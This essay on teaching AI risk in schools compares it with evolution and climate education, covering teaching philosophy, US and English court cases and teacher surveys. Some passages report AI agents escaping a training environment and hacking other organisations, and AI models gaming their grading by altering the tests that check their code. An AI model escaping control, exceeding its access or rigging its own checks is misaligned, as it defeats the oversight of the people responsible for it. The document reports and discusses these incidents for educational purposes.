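# Teaching AI Risk in Schools and Universities: Evidence from Climate Change and Evolution Education

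## What AI risk teaching is and how it compares with climate change and evolution

AI risk teaching is instruction about the harms that artificial intelligence could cause, from the errors and misuse of systems that people already have on their phones to the possibility that people lose control of far more capable ones. Schools, universities and independent organisations offer it. It is a younger field than the teaching of evolution or climate change, and researchers know much less about its effects.

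Evolution and climate change are both contested science, meaning that the public disputes them, whether or not experts do. Teachers of both subjects have spent decades dealing with parents who object and politicians who intervene, and climate teachers also have pupils whom the subject frightens. Their experience is the obvious place to look for guidance on teaching AI risk. The comparison is imperfect, though, because biologists agree that evolution occurred and climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, while people who study AI disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

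### One vocabulary, several subjects

AI risk means the possible harms of AI, from present misuse and error to loss of human control over advanced systems. AI safety is the research and practice intended to prevent those harms. AI literacy is broader and covers the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and judge AI systems.

In schools and universities, "AI safety" can mean very different things. In one "AI safety" lesson, a teacher tells twelve-year-olds never to type a password into a chatbot. A university seminar with the same title may spend a term on whether a system could learn to resist being switched off. Institutions use the term just as differently. Common Sense Media, an American organisation concerned with children and media, runs a Youth AI Safety Institute. In *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First*, its chief program officer, Yvette Renteria,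 described the institute's work as a kind of crash test. Staff pose as teenagers in trouble and record whether a chatbot detects signs of suicidal thinking. At the AI company Anthropic, safety staff work on "alignment", the problem of getting AI systems, including those more intelligent than any person, to pursue the aims their makers intend. Both groups can fairly call their work AI safety, so a headteacher who hears that the school "covers AI safety" learns very little about what is taught.

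Renteria herself distinguished "macro" risks, such as AI as a geopolitical threat, from everyday risks to children. She did not dispute that the macro risks are real and frightening. But when she set out what AI literacy should contain, she listed deepfake images, chatbots that behave like friends, the line between AI helping with creative work and doing all of it, and bias or misinformation in answers, but not loss of control.

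### The alarm of September 2026

Schools face the question now because of incidents that AI companies disclosed over a few weeks in the summer of 2026. According to a *Q&A* (2026) from UW News, the University of Washington's news office, OpenAI announced that swarms of its AI agents had escaped a training environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then announced that its own agents had broken into outside organisations.

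On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the news outlet Zeteo reproduced his posts, which accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One post in the thread had 24 million views when Zeteo copied it. Current employees of the big AI laboratories publicly agreed with him.

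The warnings were already old when they reached a new audience in September. Philip Ball, a science writer, pointed out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case in a 2014 book and that Stephen Hawking had repeated it for years. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, a researcher on AI and jobs, read the posts while walking home from her children's elementary school in Washington and stopped abruptly a block from the door. Although she knew the subject professionally, Kinder said she reacted to it as a mother.

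### What educators made of it

The largest decision by any American school system came before the alarm and had other causes. On 2 September, the Associated Press reported in *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026) that New York City would bar pupils from using AI through 8th grade (about age 14). According to the city's announcement, which Hetzscholdt (2026) reposted in *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced*, the moratorium lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the system. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade, and at most 50,000 high school students will take part in limited classroom pilots. High school students also get AI critical-thinking classes twice a year, which Renteria put at 45 minutes each. Those 90 minutes a year are the policy's only compulsory teaching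 about AI, and their stated aim is critical thinking about AI tools. Los Angeles announced its own ban in the same weeks.

When the extinction story broke, schools were already arguing about whether pupils should use AI, and much of the reaction became part of that argument. Klein (2026), in *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*, reported for the trade paper Education Week that the headlines might prompt schools to pause and review the technology more carefully. AccuTrain, a training company, summarised her article in *How Should Schools Respond to Alarms of an AI Apocalypse?* (2026) as a question about whether fear of AI would add to the existing pushback against too much technology in schools. That question is about buying software. Fewer people discussed what to tell a fifteen-year-old who asks whether the warnings are true.

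Some writers advised calm. In *Beyond the Panic*, Baule (2026) urged school leaders to see the alarm as the latest in a series of technology panics going back to Socrates' complaint that writing would ruin memory. The fears he listed, however, were cheating, surveillance, the end of student writing and weaker thinking. Past exaggerated fears about minds and homework are somewhat relevant to these. They are much less relevant to whether a future system could escape its operators, because they were not fears that a technology would act on its own. In *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, an opinion piece for Time, Karnal and Kreiter (2026) worried that gloomy talk makes people stop noticing what is going right.

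José Picardo, a British schools consultant, also used the idea of moral panic but was more careful about its limits. In *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (2026), he wrote that every school he visits holds a meeting where heads of department must write a policy for something they fear. Their worries range from what to do about homework to whether AI will end the human race, often with little in between. Since everybody feels powerless over the second question, they work on the first. Picardo's evidence is thin, as it comes from two years of conversations, but his account fits the New York policy well. He also conceded that nobody yet knows how large the harm is, and that this panic is unusual because the people building AI are among the loudest in raising the alarm.

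Bernard and McNall (2026) gave the most direct advice on frightened children in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*. They told teachers not to say "don't worry about it", and to ask first what the child has heard and which part bothers them, because the real fear is often smaller than the headline. They cited no study for this, and McNall founded a company that supplies schools with programmes of this kind. The advice may still be sound, and later evidence on fear is relevant to it.

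### How far the experts disagree

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's thread that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC the next day that 10% was a reasonable estimate. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability for literal extinction, but he saw many ways for things to go badly and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid them all.

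Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told UW News that the hacks that summer alarmed her somewhat because companies were running complex connected systems without standard safeguards and auditing. She thought security experts would have expected the result and that others were sensationalising it as "AI risk". Her colleague Noah Smith said that people had heard about the agents escaping but knew too little about the tools, permissions and safeguards their operators had set up, which heavily influenced what the agents did. Chirag Shah, at the same university, partly agreed with critics such as Timnit Gebru, who argue that the laboratories stoke this fear to distract from harms AI is already doing. He also agreed with Hinton that the security threat is real, and saw no contradiction between the two views.

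These people are partly addressing different questions. Roesner and Smith were judging what the summer's incidents prove. Coxon told CNN that he fears the use of AI to make AI more intelligent, not present models. His claim concerns systems that do not exist yet, so Smith's caution about the cage could be entirely right without refuting it. The hacks are also weak evidence for his forecast.

Ball's more fundamental objection is that the dispute is over framing rather than numbers, and that the AI industry has set the terms by presenting its own staff as the natural authorities. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about how the news coverage constructs expertise. Ball has a point, since building a language model teaches a person about language models but does not give them a track record in forecasting humanity's future. But the source of a claim does not settle whether it is true,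 and Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so that he could speak freely.

Neither source shows what share of experts holds each view, because Zeteo chose people who agreed with Coxon and UW News interviewed five academics on one campus. Together they do show that informed people hold very different views, so a lesson can't accurately present either extinction or safety as expert consensus, meaning agreement among the great majority of those who study a question.

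### Three subjects on five points

| | Evolution | Climate change | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Near-universal that it occurred | Near-universal that humans are warming the climate | Wide disagreement on the chance of catastrophe |
| Time of the danger | None; the subject is mostly the past | Present, with worse forecast | Present harms; catastrophe is a forecast |
| Pace of the facts | Core stable for over a century | Core stable for decades | New incidents and abilities within months |
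| Identities involved | Mainly religious | Mainly political | Unsettled |
| Who gains | Religious and secular movements, in influence | Fossil fuel firms from doubt, clean energy firms from concern | AI firms, possibly from alarm as well as reassurance |

The first row matters most for what a teacher may fairly say. Teaching evolution and creationism as equally supported is false balance, because the evidence strongly favours evolution. A lesson that gives only one side on the probability of an AI catastrophe makes the opposite error, treating a disputed question as settled. Agreement also varies within each subject. Climate scientists still argue about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, and hardly anyone in AI denies that chatbots make mistakes. A teacher therefore has to assess each claim separately, and a separate literature covers how to do this.

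AI risk is closer to climate change than to evolution in timing, because both subjects include predictions about the future. But a class on climate change can plot measured temperatures and then discuss projections based on the same physics. There are no comparable measurements for loss of control over a superintelligence, so a lesson on it has to consist largely of arguments, supported by incidents whose meaning experts dispute.

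Events in AI move quickly, so lessons on AI risk can go out of date sooner than lessons on climate change or evolution. Bernard and McNall suggested that teachers tell worried children that clever people are worried too, and are therefore slowing down and adding safety checks. That is a factual claim about what companies were doing in September 2026, and a teacher who keeps repeating it may be telling children something false by the following spring. The core arguments age more slowly. People still debate Bostrom's, which are twelve years old.

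In September, the sides in the AI risk debate divided more visibly by employer and discipline than by party or church, with laboratory staff on one side and many academic critics on the other. That could change quickly, and teachers of AI risk may not meet the same kind of resistance that biology teachers do.

The last row is the strangest, because oil companies did not have their engineers announce that oil might end civilisation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked whether OpenAI was trying to match Anthropic by arguing that its systems were just as scary, though he also found the behaviour concerning. Drake Thomas of Anthropic responded to similar suspicions by saying that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. A warning can be both sincere and commercially useful, so neither remark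 refutes the other. Pupils can learn to ask who benefits from a warning, provided they also learn that the answer does not settle whether the warning is right.

### What a course could change, and how anyone would know

Research on climate change and evolution education distinguishes understanding a scientific claim from accepting it as true. A student can explain natural selection perfectly in an exam and still not believe that humans and apes share ancestors. Biology and climate teachers can reasonably hope for both. In AI risk teaching, however, a student who can state the case for loss of control and the best replies to it, and then judges the danger remote, has learned the subject as well as one who comes out alarmed. Whether a course raises or lowers students' estimates of doom therefore does not show whether it succeeded.

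Worry also needs to be distinguished from impairment. Kinder's shock on the pavement was worry, which a reasonable person might feel on reading that experts put the chance of human extinction at one in ten. Impairment begins when fear disrupts sleep, schoolwork or friendships. Researchers can't distinguish the two with a questionnaire whose only question is "are you worried about AI?"

The conclusions we can draw about a course depend on the kind of study. A survey measures how common something is. Common Sense Media's national survey, which Renteria cited, found that 44% of teenagers had seen an AI tool banned at their school, and that 59% of those, or about a quarter of all teenagers, had used it anyway on a personal device. The survey cannot show whether the bans reduced use, because schools with bans may differ in other ways from schools without them.

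A natural experiment estimates cause and effect from a change made for reasons other than research, such as a new curriculum. New York's moratorium might serve, but Coxon resigned six days after the city announced it, so comparing pupils before and after would not separate the effects of the policy from those of the panic around the resignation. Researchers would need a comparison group of similar pupils who lived through the same news in a city without the policy. A randomized trial assigns students, classes or schools by chance to receive a lesson or not. This removes the selection effect, the difference that arises because students who sign up for an AI risk course were probably more interested or more afraid to begin with. The result applies only to the lesson tested, the students who took it and the period over which researchers measured its effects.

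## When a question should be taught as open: arguments and court rulings

A teacher who assesses claims about AI one at a time needs a rule for deciding which to settle and which to leave to the class. Philosophers of education have argued over that rule since at least 1981, when Robert Dearden discussed it in an article. They distinguish directive teaching, where the teacher intends pupils to come to believe a particular answer, from non-directive teaching, or teaching a question as open, where the teacher wants pupils to understand several answers and does not push any.

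Aldridge (2026), in *Reading Task*, a study guide to the work of the philosopher Michael Hand, warns readers not to confuse the difference between directive and non-directive teaching with the difference between lecturing and enquiry. Teaching can be directive even when pupils are enquiring, as in school experiments. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, observes that when an experiment fails to produce the expected result, the teacher tells the class that it did the experiment wrongly, not that it has made an important discovery.

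### Three rules for calling a question open

The simplest rule is the behavioural criterion, which counts a question as controversial if a number of people dispute it. On this view, schools should teach such questions as open because they should not take sides in controversies. Dearden and Hand both rejected the criterion because it makes too many questions controversial. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) quotes Dearden's complaint that "even the shape of the Earth becomes at once controversial". He feared that pupils would come to think truth is whatever some group regards as true.

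Anders and Shudak propose a narrower rule, under which a question is open if and only if it is prevalent in pupils' lives and experts actually dispute it. This rules out teaching the shape of the earth as an open question. But somebody still has to choose the experts, and Philip Ball complained that in coverage of AI the industry had put forward its own staff as experts. It is also unclear who would count as an expert on how much risk a society should accept.

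The political criterion applies to moral questions and starts from a liberal view of the state. On this view, a liberal democracy may enforce the values it depends on, such as basic rights and liberties, but must leave other moral matters to private judgement. Because public school teachers act for the state, they should endorse only the moral positions that these values require and teach other moral questions as open.

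Hand objected to reasoning from what the state may enforce to what teachers may recommend. A state that enforces a value issues commands, whereas a teacher who recommends something gives advice. The state should not force anyone to eat vegetables, yet schools can reasonably promote healthy eating. A defender of the criterion can answer that advice is different when the audience has to attend. In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), a case about creationism, the U.S. Supreme Court majority emphasized that attendance is compulsory and that children are impressionable and model themselves on teachers. Changes in public values are a harder problem for the criterion. Anders and Shudak give the example of divorce. When people thought divorce threatened the family, and therefore democracy, the criterion would have required teachers to condemn it. Now it would require them to treat divorce as acceptable.

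Dearden and Hand preferred the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only if more than one answer can reasonably be held on the evidence. Hand took the aim of education to be giving pupils the capacity and inclination to think and act rationally, which means accepting a claim if and only if the evidence for it is adequate. He argued that when a teacher stays neutral on a claim with decisive support, pupils learn that consensus is what justifies belief. A teacher who persuades pupils of a claim without decisive support must have used something other than evidence to do so. He concluded that schools should teach as open exactly those issues on which, in Dearden's words, "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason".

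This rule can require teachers to take a side on a disputed question. Hand examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong and found none rationally defensible. He concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable, no matter how many people disagree.

The argument for the rule has gaps, however. Warnick and Smith, two critics of Hand, pointed out that when a maths teacher withholds the answer to a problem, pupils don't conclude that there isn't one, because they understand that they are supposed to find it. Tillson accepts this and adds that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making disbelief unreasonable, and that a teacher could pass on such a belief by honest argument alone.

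Tillson keeps the rule anyway for what he calls momentous propositions, where failing to believe the truth has serious consequences. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker with lung cancer asks why nobody warned him, and his doctor replies that he never asked. People who know something this important have a duty to volunteer it, and a teacher who leaves it to class discussion fails to do so. But a teacher who presents an unproven claim as fact also does wrong, by giving pupils undue confidence and closing off alternatives that may be true.

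Tillson tells teachers to follow expert consensus because they cannot check most of the evidence themselves. He concedes that Darwin's theory was already knowledge while Darwin's colleagues were still divided over it. A school that waits for consensus will therefore sometimes teach what is known too late, which could matter a great deal for a danger that may be only years away. But otherwise each teacher would have to guess which dissenters will turn out to be right, and there is no reason to expect teachers to be good at this.

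Cooling (2012), in *What is a controversial issue?*, questioned how Hand's rule handles religious beliefs, and Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argued that the search for a criterion rests on false assumptions. Some liberals would let teachers use the rule only within limits that politically reasonable citizens accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replied that this position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. Hand reviewed the objections in *Revisited* (2025) and still defends his rule. His rule is the most useful of the three for AI risk because it makes the teacher look at the evidence for each claim.

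### Questions that move

Diana Hess, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the American education magazine Kappan that teachers should ask whether a question is empirical or about policy, and whether it is open or settled. Whether humans are changing the climate is a settled empirical question, so a class debate about it would be "highly problematic". What to do about climate change is an open policy question, and pupils should debate it.

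A question's status can change. Learning Forward's *Learning to teach controversial issues* (2022) uses Hess's term "tipping" for questions moving from open to settled or back. Jordan (2021), writing about a 2015 book by Hess and Paula McAvoy, describes whether women should vote as a settled question, whether to raise immigration quotas as an open one, and same-sex marriage as one that was moving from open to settled in the United States when the book appeared.

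For political issues, Hess and McAvoy, in *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, propose a test of "political authenticity", under which teachers should present an issue as open if it has traction on ballots, in courts, in party platforms, in legislatures or in political movements. Unlike Hand's political criterion, which is based on what public values imply, this test is based on what people are fighting over. A well-organised movement can therefore reopen a question by getting a bill introduced, even if its case is weak. Hess avoids the worst of this problem by holding that the causes of climate change are settled despite the political fight over them. Her method works well when the facts are settled and only the policy is open, but with AI, some of the most important empirical questions are open as well.

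### What a teacher may do with an opinion

When a question is open, a teacher can act as a neutral chair, who makes sure the serious positions are discussed but doesn't say which is right. Doing this with a settled question creates false balance, so the teacher should instead advocate for the answer and show the evidence for it. A teacher can also state a view openly while treating the others fairly.

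Warnick and Smith recommend a version of this third role, which they call "soft-directive" teaching. The teacher says which position seems most reasonable and why, then asks pupils to think about why it might be wrong. They would allow it on both settled and unsettled questions. Tillson objects that a teacher would then use the same tone to say that dinosaurs existed and that an asteroid killed them off, although he regards only the first as known. The role suits open questions better, provided pupils can tell they are hearing an opinion.

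Teachers often worry that pupils will copy their opinions. Hess and McAvoy studied older high school students and found no sign that classes moved towards their teacher's ideology. In their survey, 79% of students thought it fine for teachers to share personal views, and about 23% thought they might adopt those views. This second group was more likely to come from poorer families and to know little about politics. Students disliked teachers who pushed their opinions, and some whose teachers did not share their views said they enjoyed having to think more. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and people are poor judges of what influences them. Hess told Kappan that she suspects younger pupils would react differently, so a teacher of twelve-year-olds has more reason not to share personal views.

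Indoctrination is worse than sharing an opinion. Hand defines it as using means other than evidence to get pupils to believe a claim that is not known to be true, though he allowed an exception for teachers whom pupils regard as authorities on the matter. Teaching a well-supported claim with confidence is not indoctrination. Aldridge explains that the hope is for children to accept the claim because it is stronger than the alternatives, not because they fear what will happen otherwise.

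Hand defined directive teaching by the teacher's intention, which Tillson thinks is too lenient. A teacher can steer a class without meaning to, by nodding at one pupil, raising an eyebrow at another or challenging only the answers that seem wrong, which Tillson calls "micro-directivity". He also suggests looking at what teachers mark as incorrect. By these standards, a teacher who used ominous film clips to convince a class that AI will take over would be indoctrinating it, even if the takeover later happened. So would a teacher who used ridicule to persuade it that the danger is nonsense. An exam also should not penalise a pupil whose estimate of the danger differs from the teacher's.

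### How equal time failed in American courts

American law on teaching evolution began with outright bans. At least 20 states considered one in the 1920s, according to *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022). Tennessee passed its ban, the Butler Act, and in 1925 a court convicted the teacher John Scopes of breaking it. Time's *Education* reported that the Supreme Court of Tennessee threw out the conviction in *John Thomas Scopes v. The State* (1927) because the trial judge had set the $100 fine himself, when only a jury could impose a fine above $50. The judges recommended dropping "this bizarre case". They did not find the law unconstitutional, and it remained in force until the legislature repealed it in 1967.

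A year later, in *Epperson v. Arkansas*, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it illegal to teach evolution or use a textbook that mentioned it. The Court held that because the First Amendment bars government from establishing a religion, a state cannot tailor teaching to the doctrines of any sect. Creationists could no longer have evolution banned from schools, so they began to ask for equal time for creationism.

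Louisiana's law on "balanced treatment" required schools that taught either evolution or "creation science" to teach the other too, but allowed them to teach neither. The state defended it as academic freedom and basic fairness. In *Edwards v. Aguillard* the Supreme Court rejected both defences. Teachers were already free to present any scientific theory, so the law gave them no new freedom and took some away. It provided curriculum guides for creation science but none for evolution, and it protected only creation scientists from discrimination. None of Louisiana's other course requirements, in subjects such as civics and driver training, demanded equal time for opposing opinions. The bill's sponsor had told legislators that he would prefer schools to teach neither theory. The Court struck down the law by seven votes to two, and the majority found that its primary purpose was to advance a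 religious belief.

The Court added that a state could still require schools to teach scientific critiques of prevailing theories. Supporters of intelligent design, the view that life shows signs of an intelligent designer, used this allowance under the slogan "teach the controversy". In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 that pupils should hear about "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and about alternatives, including intelligent design. The board decided that teachers should read pupils a disclaimer to this effect before lessons on evolution.

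Families sued, and in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), Judge John Jones of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ruled the policy unconstitutional. He called intelligent design "nothing less than the progeny of creationism", according to the Pew Research Center's *District Court Contends that Dover, Pa., Challenge to Teaching Evolution*. He also examined its scientific claims in detail and rejected them. Legal observers quoted in Cavanagh's *Possible Road Map Seen in Dover Case* (2006) thought this might make the ruling an authoritative guide for other schools, although a district court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

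The judges in these cases were applying a rule about religion, not the epistemic criterion. In *Edwards*, the Supreme Court struck down the creationist law because of its religious purpose, a ground that would not apply to a law requiring equal time for a bad secular theory. So these rulings would probably not stop a state from requiring equal time for AI optimists and pessimists, or from banning lessons on AI risk altogether. The Court has since abandoned the three-part test it used in *Edwards*, which makes the case a less certain guide even on religion.

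### The English duty of balance

In England, section 406 of the Education Act 1996 requires schools to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that pupils get "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come up.

The leading case on these words concerned climate change. In 2007 the government sent every state secondary school a copy of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about global warming. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons at state school, asked the courts to declare this unlawful. In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills* (2007), Mr Justice Burton of the High Court took "partisan" to mean one-sided and accepted that the film was political. But he held that a school can show pupils a partisan film without promoting its views. Otherwise,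 he reasoned, a history teacher could never show Nazi propaganda.

Dimmock's lawyer argued that balance meant "equal air time", but Burton read "balanced" as "nothing more than fair and dispassionate". In his example, a teacher could express a strong preference for the theory that the moon is not made of green cheese and mention the alternative only briefly. The two sections did not apply to scientific questions, so teachers had no duty to be neutral between the great majority of climate scientists and a few dissenters.

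The government still had to change its materials. Burton accepted that the film's four main scientific claims, including that human emissions are the main cause of warming, had very good support. He then listed nine "errors" (the quotation marks are his) where Gore departed from the scientific consensus or lacked evidence. Gore's images of Manhattan and Shanghai under water suggested that sea level might soon rise by seven metres, when the consensus was that this would take millennia. Gore also said that people from Pacific islands had already evacuated to New Zealand, but there was no evidence of this. Burton said that some of the errors arose from "alarmism and exaggeration" in support of a political case.

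The original teaching notes corrected none of this adequately, and they invited pupils to consider what pressure could be put on politicians. Burton concluded that distributing the film with those notes would have broken the law. During the case the government rewrote the notes to point out the errors and remove the question about pressure, and it agreed to send every school a printed copy. Burton therefore made no order against the film.

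### Sorting four claims about AI

A lesson on AI risk could easily contain all four claims in the table below. The political criterion covers only moral questions, so it doesn't apply to most of these claims.

| Claim | Behavioural criterion | Political criterion | Epistemic criterion | English duty of balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models have gamed their grading in training | Open if enough people deny it | Does not apply | Settled: teach as true | Does not apply |
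| AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected | Open if enough people deny it | Does not apply | Settled for recent years | Does not apply |
| An AI takeover within a few years is likely | Open | Does not apply | Open | Applies once it supports a political case |
| Development should be paused | Open | Open | Open | Applies |

The claim about grading describes events that AI companies have recorded in their own models and published. During training, a program or another model scores an AI system's output, and the system learns to do whatever raises the score. Sometimes it raises the score without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that check its code. Pupils may fairly argue about whether "gamed" implies intention, but a teacher who held a debate on whether the gaming happens would be doing what Hess warns against with climate change.

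A class can check the claim that forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress by comparing dated predictions with what later systems could do. The record of the past two years supports the claim. The teacher should specify the period and the forecasters, and should add that past underestimates do not prove that the next forecasts will also be too slow.

The takeover claim is about the future, and informed people disagree about it. Dearden listed four kinds of controversy: over insufficient evidence, over how to weigh considerations, over which considerations are relevant, and between whole worldviews. The dispute over takeover is mainly the first kind and partly the third, since people disagree about whether past technology panics are relevant to AI. Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates are alarming, but they don't support calling takeover "likely", because neither is high enough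 and both concerned extinction rather than takeover.

Even when a forecast is open, what experts believe about it can be a settled fact. Some senior people in the field put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or more, and the fact that they do is momentous in Tillson's sense. A teacher can therefore teach that fact directively while leaving open whether those people are right. The same applies to the fact that other informed people think the alarm is exaggerated.

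Whether to pause AI development is a policy question. Two people who agree exactly on the odds of a takeover can disagree about a pause because they weigh the medical benefits of AI differently, or because one doubts that other countries would comply. A teacher in England may not promote either answer. Burton endorsed a list of warning signs for partisan material that would be useful here. It includes misleading use of data, content that pupils cannot test for themselves, and praising one side's motives while demonising the other's. Materials from an AI company or from a campaign for a pause could show any of these signs.

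No single rule about balance fits all four claims. If a school always presented two sides, it would cast doubt on documented behaviour, but it would end up campaigning for or against a pause if it always taught a conclusion. The government's notes for Gore's film asked teachers to separate undisputed science, science that a small minority disputes, and political debate. A lesson on AI risk needs another category for forecasts that divide experts. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson similarly separates disputes between experts and the public, such as the one over evolution, from disputes among experts alone. She uses the term "maximum controversy" for a dispute with the features of both, and the takeover claim comes close to being one.

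Teachers also need to check whether the evidence for one claim supports the next. Gore's film moved from well-supported science to flooded cities without marking where the strong evidence ended. A lesson could do the same by starting with an AI model that altered its tests and ending with the loss of human control, as if the first proved the second. The incident is relevant evidence because it shows that training can produce behaviour its designers did not want. How much it should raise anyone's estimate of the likelihood of a takeover is part of the open question, which pupils can work on themselves.

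## Surveys of teachers: what students are told about evolution and climate change

By the epistemic criterion, schools should teach the cause of recent global warming as settled. In the 2014–15 school year, nearly half of the American science teachers who covered the subject did not teach it that way. *Climate confusion among U.S. teachers* (Plutzer, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2016) reports this finding from the first nationally representative survey of how science teachers handle climate change. Eric Plutzer, a political scientist at Penn State University, ran the survey with the National Center for Science Education, which funded it. The center is an American non-profit that supports the teaching of evolution and climate science. Plutzer's team wrote to a random sample of 5,000 teachers in public middle and high schools, and 1,500 completed the questionnaire.

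About three in four of the teachers surveyed spent at least an hour of class time on recent global warming, so almost every American pupil hears something about it. The median teacher gave it one to two hours, so most pupils don't hear much.

The researchers also asked teachers whether they agreed with two statements about what they said in those hours. The first was that they emphasize the scientific consensus that greenhouse gases from fossil fuels are the main cause of warming. The second was that they emphasize that many scientists think the causes are probably natural. Among those who taught the subject, 54% agreed with only the first statement. Another 31% agreed with both, which the researchers called sending mixed messages, and 10% agreed with only the second, which they called denial. The remaining 5% agreed with neither and so avoided the question of causes.

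Few teachers strongly promoted the natural explanation, as only 4.5% of the whole sample agreed strongly with the second statement. *Mixed Messages* (Plutzer, Hannah et al., 2016), the longer report on the same survey, describes classroom teaching in more detail. About 80% of those who taught the subject encouraged students to debate the causes. Of all the teachers, 27% had given equal time to views that cast doubt on human responsibility, and another 48% said they might. Only 8% had discouraged debate on the grounds that most climate scepticism is bad science.

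### Three explanations for mixed messages

Open pressure on teachers is too rare to explain the mixed messages about climate. In the survey by Plutzer and his colleagues, only 4.4% of teachers reported pressure not to teach the human causes of warming, and slightly more reported pressure to teach them, mostly from fellow teachers. In an earlier survey, 22% reported pressure not to teach evolution.

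Fear of pressure is harder to rule out. A teacher who presents both sides gives parents little to complain about, so hedging could be one reason so few teachers reported pressure. In Penn State's *Research suggests teachers may be sending mixed messages on climate change*, Plutzer suggested that some teachers are timid about the consensus because they don't want a controversy in their classroom. A 2019 poll by NPR and Ipsos found that many teachers worried about parents' complaints. According to the World Economic Forum's *Most US students aren't learning about climate change* (2019), 55% of the teachers in that poll did not cover climate change at all, though many of them thought it lay outside their subject.

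There is stronger evidence that teachers' knowledge of climate science is weak. More than 95% of active climate scientists attribute recent warming to human activity. When asked for this proportion, only 30% of middle-school and 45% of high-school science teachers in the survey chose the correct range, 81% to 100%. Teachers also had trouble with the mechanism. Asked to plan a short unit on greenhouse gases, 42% gave high priority to ozone depletion, which is a different problem. Only 24% gave high priority to the difference in wavelength between incoming sunlight and outgoing heat, which is why the gases trap warmth.

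Fewer than half of the teachers had received any instruction in climate change at college, and half had finished their science training in the 1990s or earlier. At the start of that decade, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had not yet found a consensus that human influence outweighed natural variation. Some teachers may have been passing on what they had learned as students. A teacher who believes that a large minority of experts disagree also has a decent reason to present both sides.

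The third explanation is the teacher's own politics. The survey asked teachers to place themselves on a seven-point scale with the statement "It's not the government's business to protect people from themselves" at one end. Their answers were a better predictor of how they taught than any measure of their education or knowledge. Those who leaned towards that statement were the most willing to teach both sides. Plutzer and his colleagues concluded that more science training might not improve how conservative teachers teach.

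However, knowledge and politics are hard to separate. Teachers who leaned that way were also much less likely to know how far scientists agree, and none of the few who denied that warming was happening chose the right band. A single survey can't show whether ignorance of the consensus leads people to reject human causes, or whether rejecting them leads people to assume that experts are split. But politics is unlikely to explain why 48% of the teachers who accepted that humans are the main cause did not know that the great majority of scientists agreed with them.

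Many teachers probably also encourage debate about the causes of warming simply because they think it is good teaching. *Teaching Climate Change in Middle Schools and High Schools* (Plutzer and Hannah, 2018) found that right-leaning teachers were much more likely to encourage such debate, but that large numbers of teachers of every political position and level of expertise did so too. If a teacher already knows the consensus but believes that pupils learn more by arguing about it, a course in climate science would change little.

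### The cautious middle in biology

Plutzer had seen similar hedging in biology. In spring 2007, less than two years after the Dover trial, he and his Penn State colleague Michael Berkman surveyed 939 high-school biology teachers. In *An Evolving Controversy*, Berkman and Plutzer (2012) classified 28% as advocates of evolution, who taught it as established fact and as the theme that unifies biology. Another 13% were advocates of creationism, who spent at least an hour presenting it as a valid scientific alternative. They called the other 60% the "cautious middle".

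Of this middle group, 85% accepted evolution, but they wanted to avoid conflict and described three main ways of doing so. Some taught only microevolution, meaning change within a species, and left out how new species arise. Others justified teaching evolution by pointing to the exam. A New York teacher told pupils, "I don't care if they believe in evolution or not", as long as they could answer the test questions. A third group presented several explanations and told pupils to make up their own minds, although a class with 10 to 15 hours for the whole topic can hardly assess thousands of scientific papers.

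Berkman and Plutzer think these teachers may damage scientific literacy more than the open creationists do. There are far more of these teachers, and creationists use the same tactics to make evolution look like a matter of taste. Their claim is plausible, but the survey did not test any pupils.

The New York teacher's remark is more defensible than they allow, since a teacher might reasonably test whether pupils understand evolution without requiring them to accept it. But teachers don't tell pupils that accepting the existence of electrons is optional, so pupils who hear this about evolution can easily infer that the evidence for it is weak.

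Berkman and Plutzer attribute much of the nervousness about teaching evolution among teachers who accept it to a lack of confidence. Only slightly more than a third of the cautious middle had taken a college course in evolution, about the same share as the creationists, compared with more than half of the evolution advocates. In a later study, they interviewed 35 trainee biology teachers on four Pennsylvania campuses. According to *Teachers first, scientists second* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015), many of the trainees worried about controversy and planned to deal with creationist pupils through classroom management rather than biology. In *Why many U.S. biology teachers are 'wishy-washy'* (Science in the Classroom, 2015), Berkman said that teachers who are not confident of their knowledge of evolution are less likely to teach it.

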